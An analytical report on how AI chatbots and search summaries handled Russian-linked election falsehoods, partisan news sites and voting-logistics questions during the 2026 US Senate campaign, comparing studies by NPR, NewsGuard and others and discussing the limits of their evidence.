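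Such a caution can be of little use. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; the claim came from a fake video in its name. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count the answer as a debunking.

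Google's search summaries debunked the falsehoods most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 summaries. Google disagreed with the method and called the questions rare and unrepresentative. The failure rates may therefore not be typical of everyday use, but this matters less for comparing the products, since they all got the same questions. Microsoft said its answers rely on search results and it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

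Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots often accepted false details in a question. Their result may differ from this one because of what was available online. They altered the details themselves, so no page existed to correct them, while a widely spread propaganda story usually attracts fact-checks. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Claude's answers fit this pattern, since state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

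This also helps reconcile the test with NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites. A fact-checker can show that Russia, not Ukraine, shelled a monastery, but would find it much harder to refute the statement that a senator "is leading efforts" against fentanyl, and few people would try. Partisan local sites can therefore mislead readers without publishing the kind of lie that chatbots have become fairly good at catching.

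Chatbots can still repeat a new falsehood before anyone has checked it. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The false stories in NPR's test had first appeared between December and July, so many of them had circulated for weeks or months before the test. The test therefore shows little about how chatbots handle a story in its first hours, which matter most when people are already voting.

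### Wrong answers about how to vote

Voters also ask chatbots practical questions, such as when and where they can vote. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI products answer common questions from voters in 63 closely fought races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study covered 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. The study also found large gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish.

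In a nonprofit's test in October, 14% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's regular website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

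The choice of sources may explain part of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT. In the tests by Miyazaki and Thompson, GPT often cited state election offices, which publish the official rules, while Claude almost never cited government sites. A news article about a deadline can go out of date, and a chatbot that repeats it accurately will then give a wrong answer. But the questions differed between the two studies, and two chatbots are too few to establish a pattern.

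CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models, but that state and local sources still give voters more complete information. Chatbots could easily fix this for voting logistics by always citing the state's official source, but there is no official source on which candidate has done more about fentanyl.

### How many people asked, and whether it changed their votes

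In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In 2024, about one in seven voters had used AI for election information, according to Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*. Use has probably grown, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the 2026 figure covers adults rather than voters and includes people who only planned to use AI.

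Multiplying the 21% by NewsGuard's 48.2% would not give a useful estimate of the share of Americans who saw a partisan site cited as news. Some of the 21% may never have asked a question, others will have asked many, and the 48.2% applies only to subjects that the partisan sites had covered.

NewsGuard counted citations, Miyazaki and Thompson traced sources, and the other studies tested whether answers were correct. None of them measured an effect on votes or opinions, and no other published study of the 2026 campaign appears to have done so. The closest evidence comes from experiments outside the campaign, such as the one at Yale, in which slanted summaries of unfamiliar events moved opinions slightly.

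An effect on votes would probably be smaller still in a Senate race, because most voters know which party they prefer and the ballot shows each candidate's party. Chatbots could have more influence in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't use a party label to choose. Wrong information about voting logistics could matter in any race, because missing a deadline can keep people from voting even if their views haven't changed.

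Researchers could run a direct test fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read one of three answers about a little-known candidate: one that cites a partisan site by name only, one that also names the site's owner, and one that draws on established news outlets. If the first group's views were closer to the site's position than the third group's, the choice of source would have changed opinions. The second group would show whether naming the owner, which 80 of NewsGuard's 81 answers did not do, is enough to prevent this.
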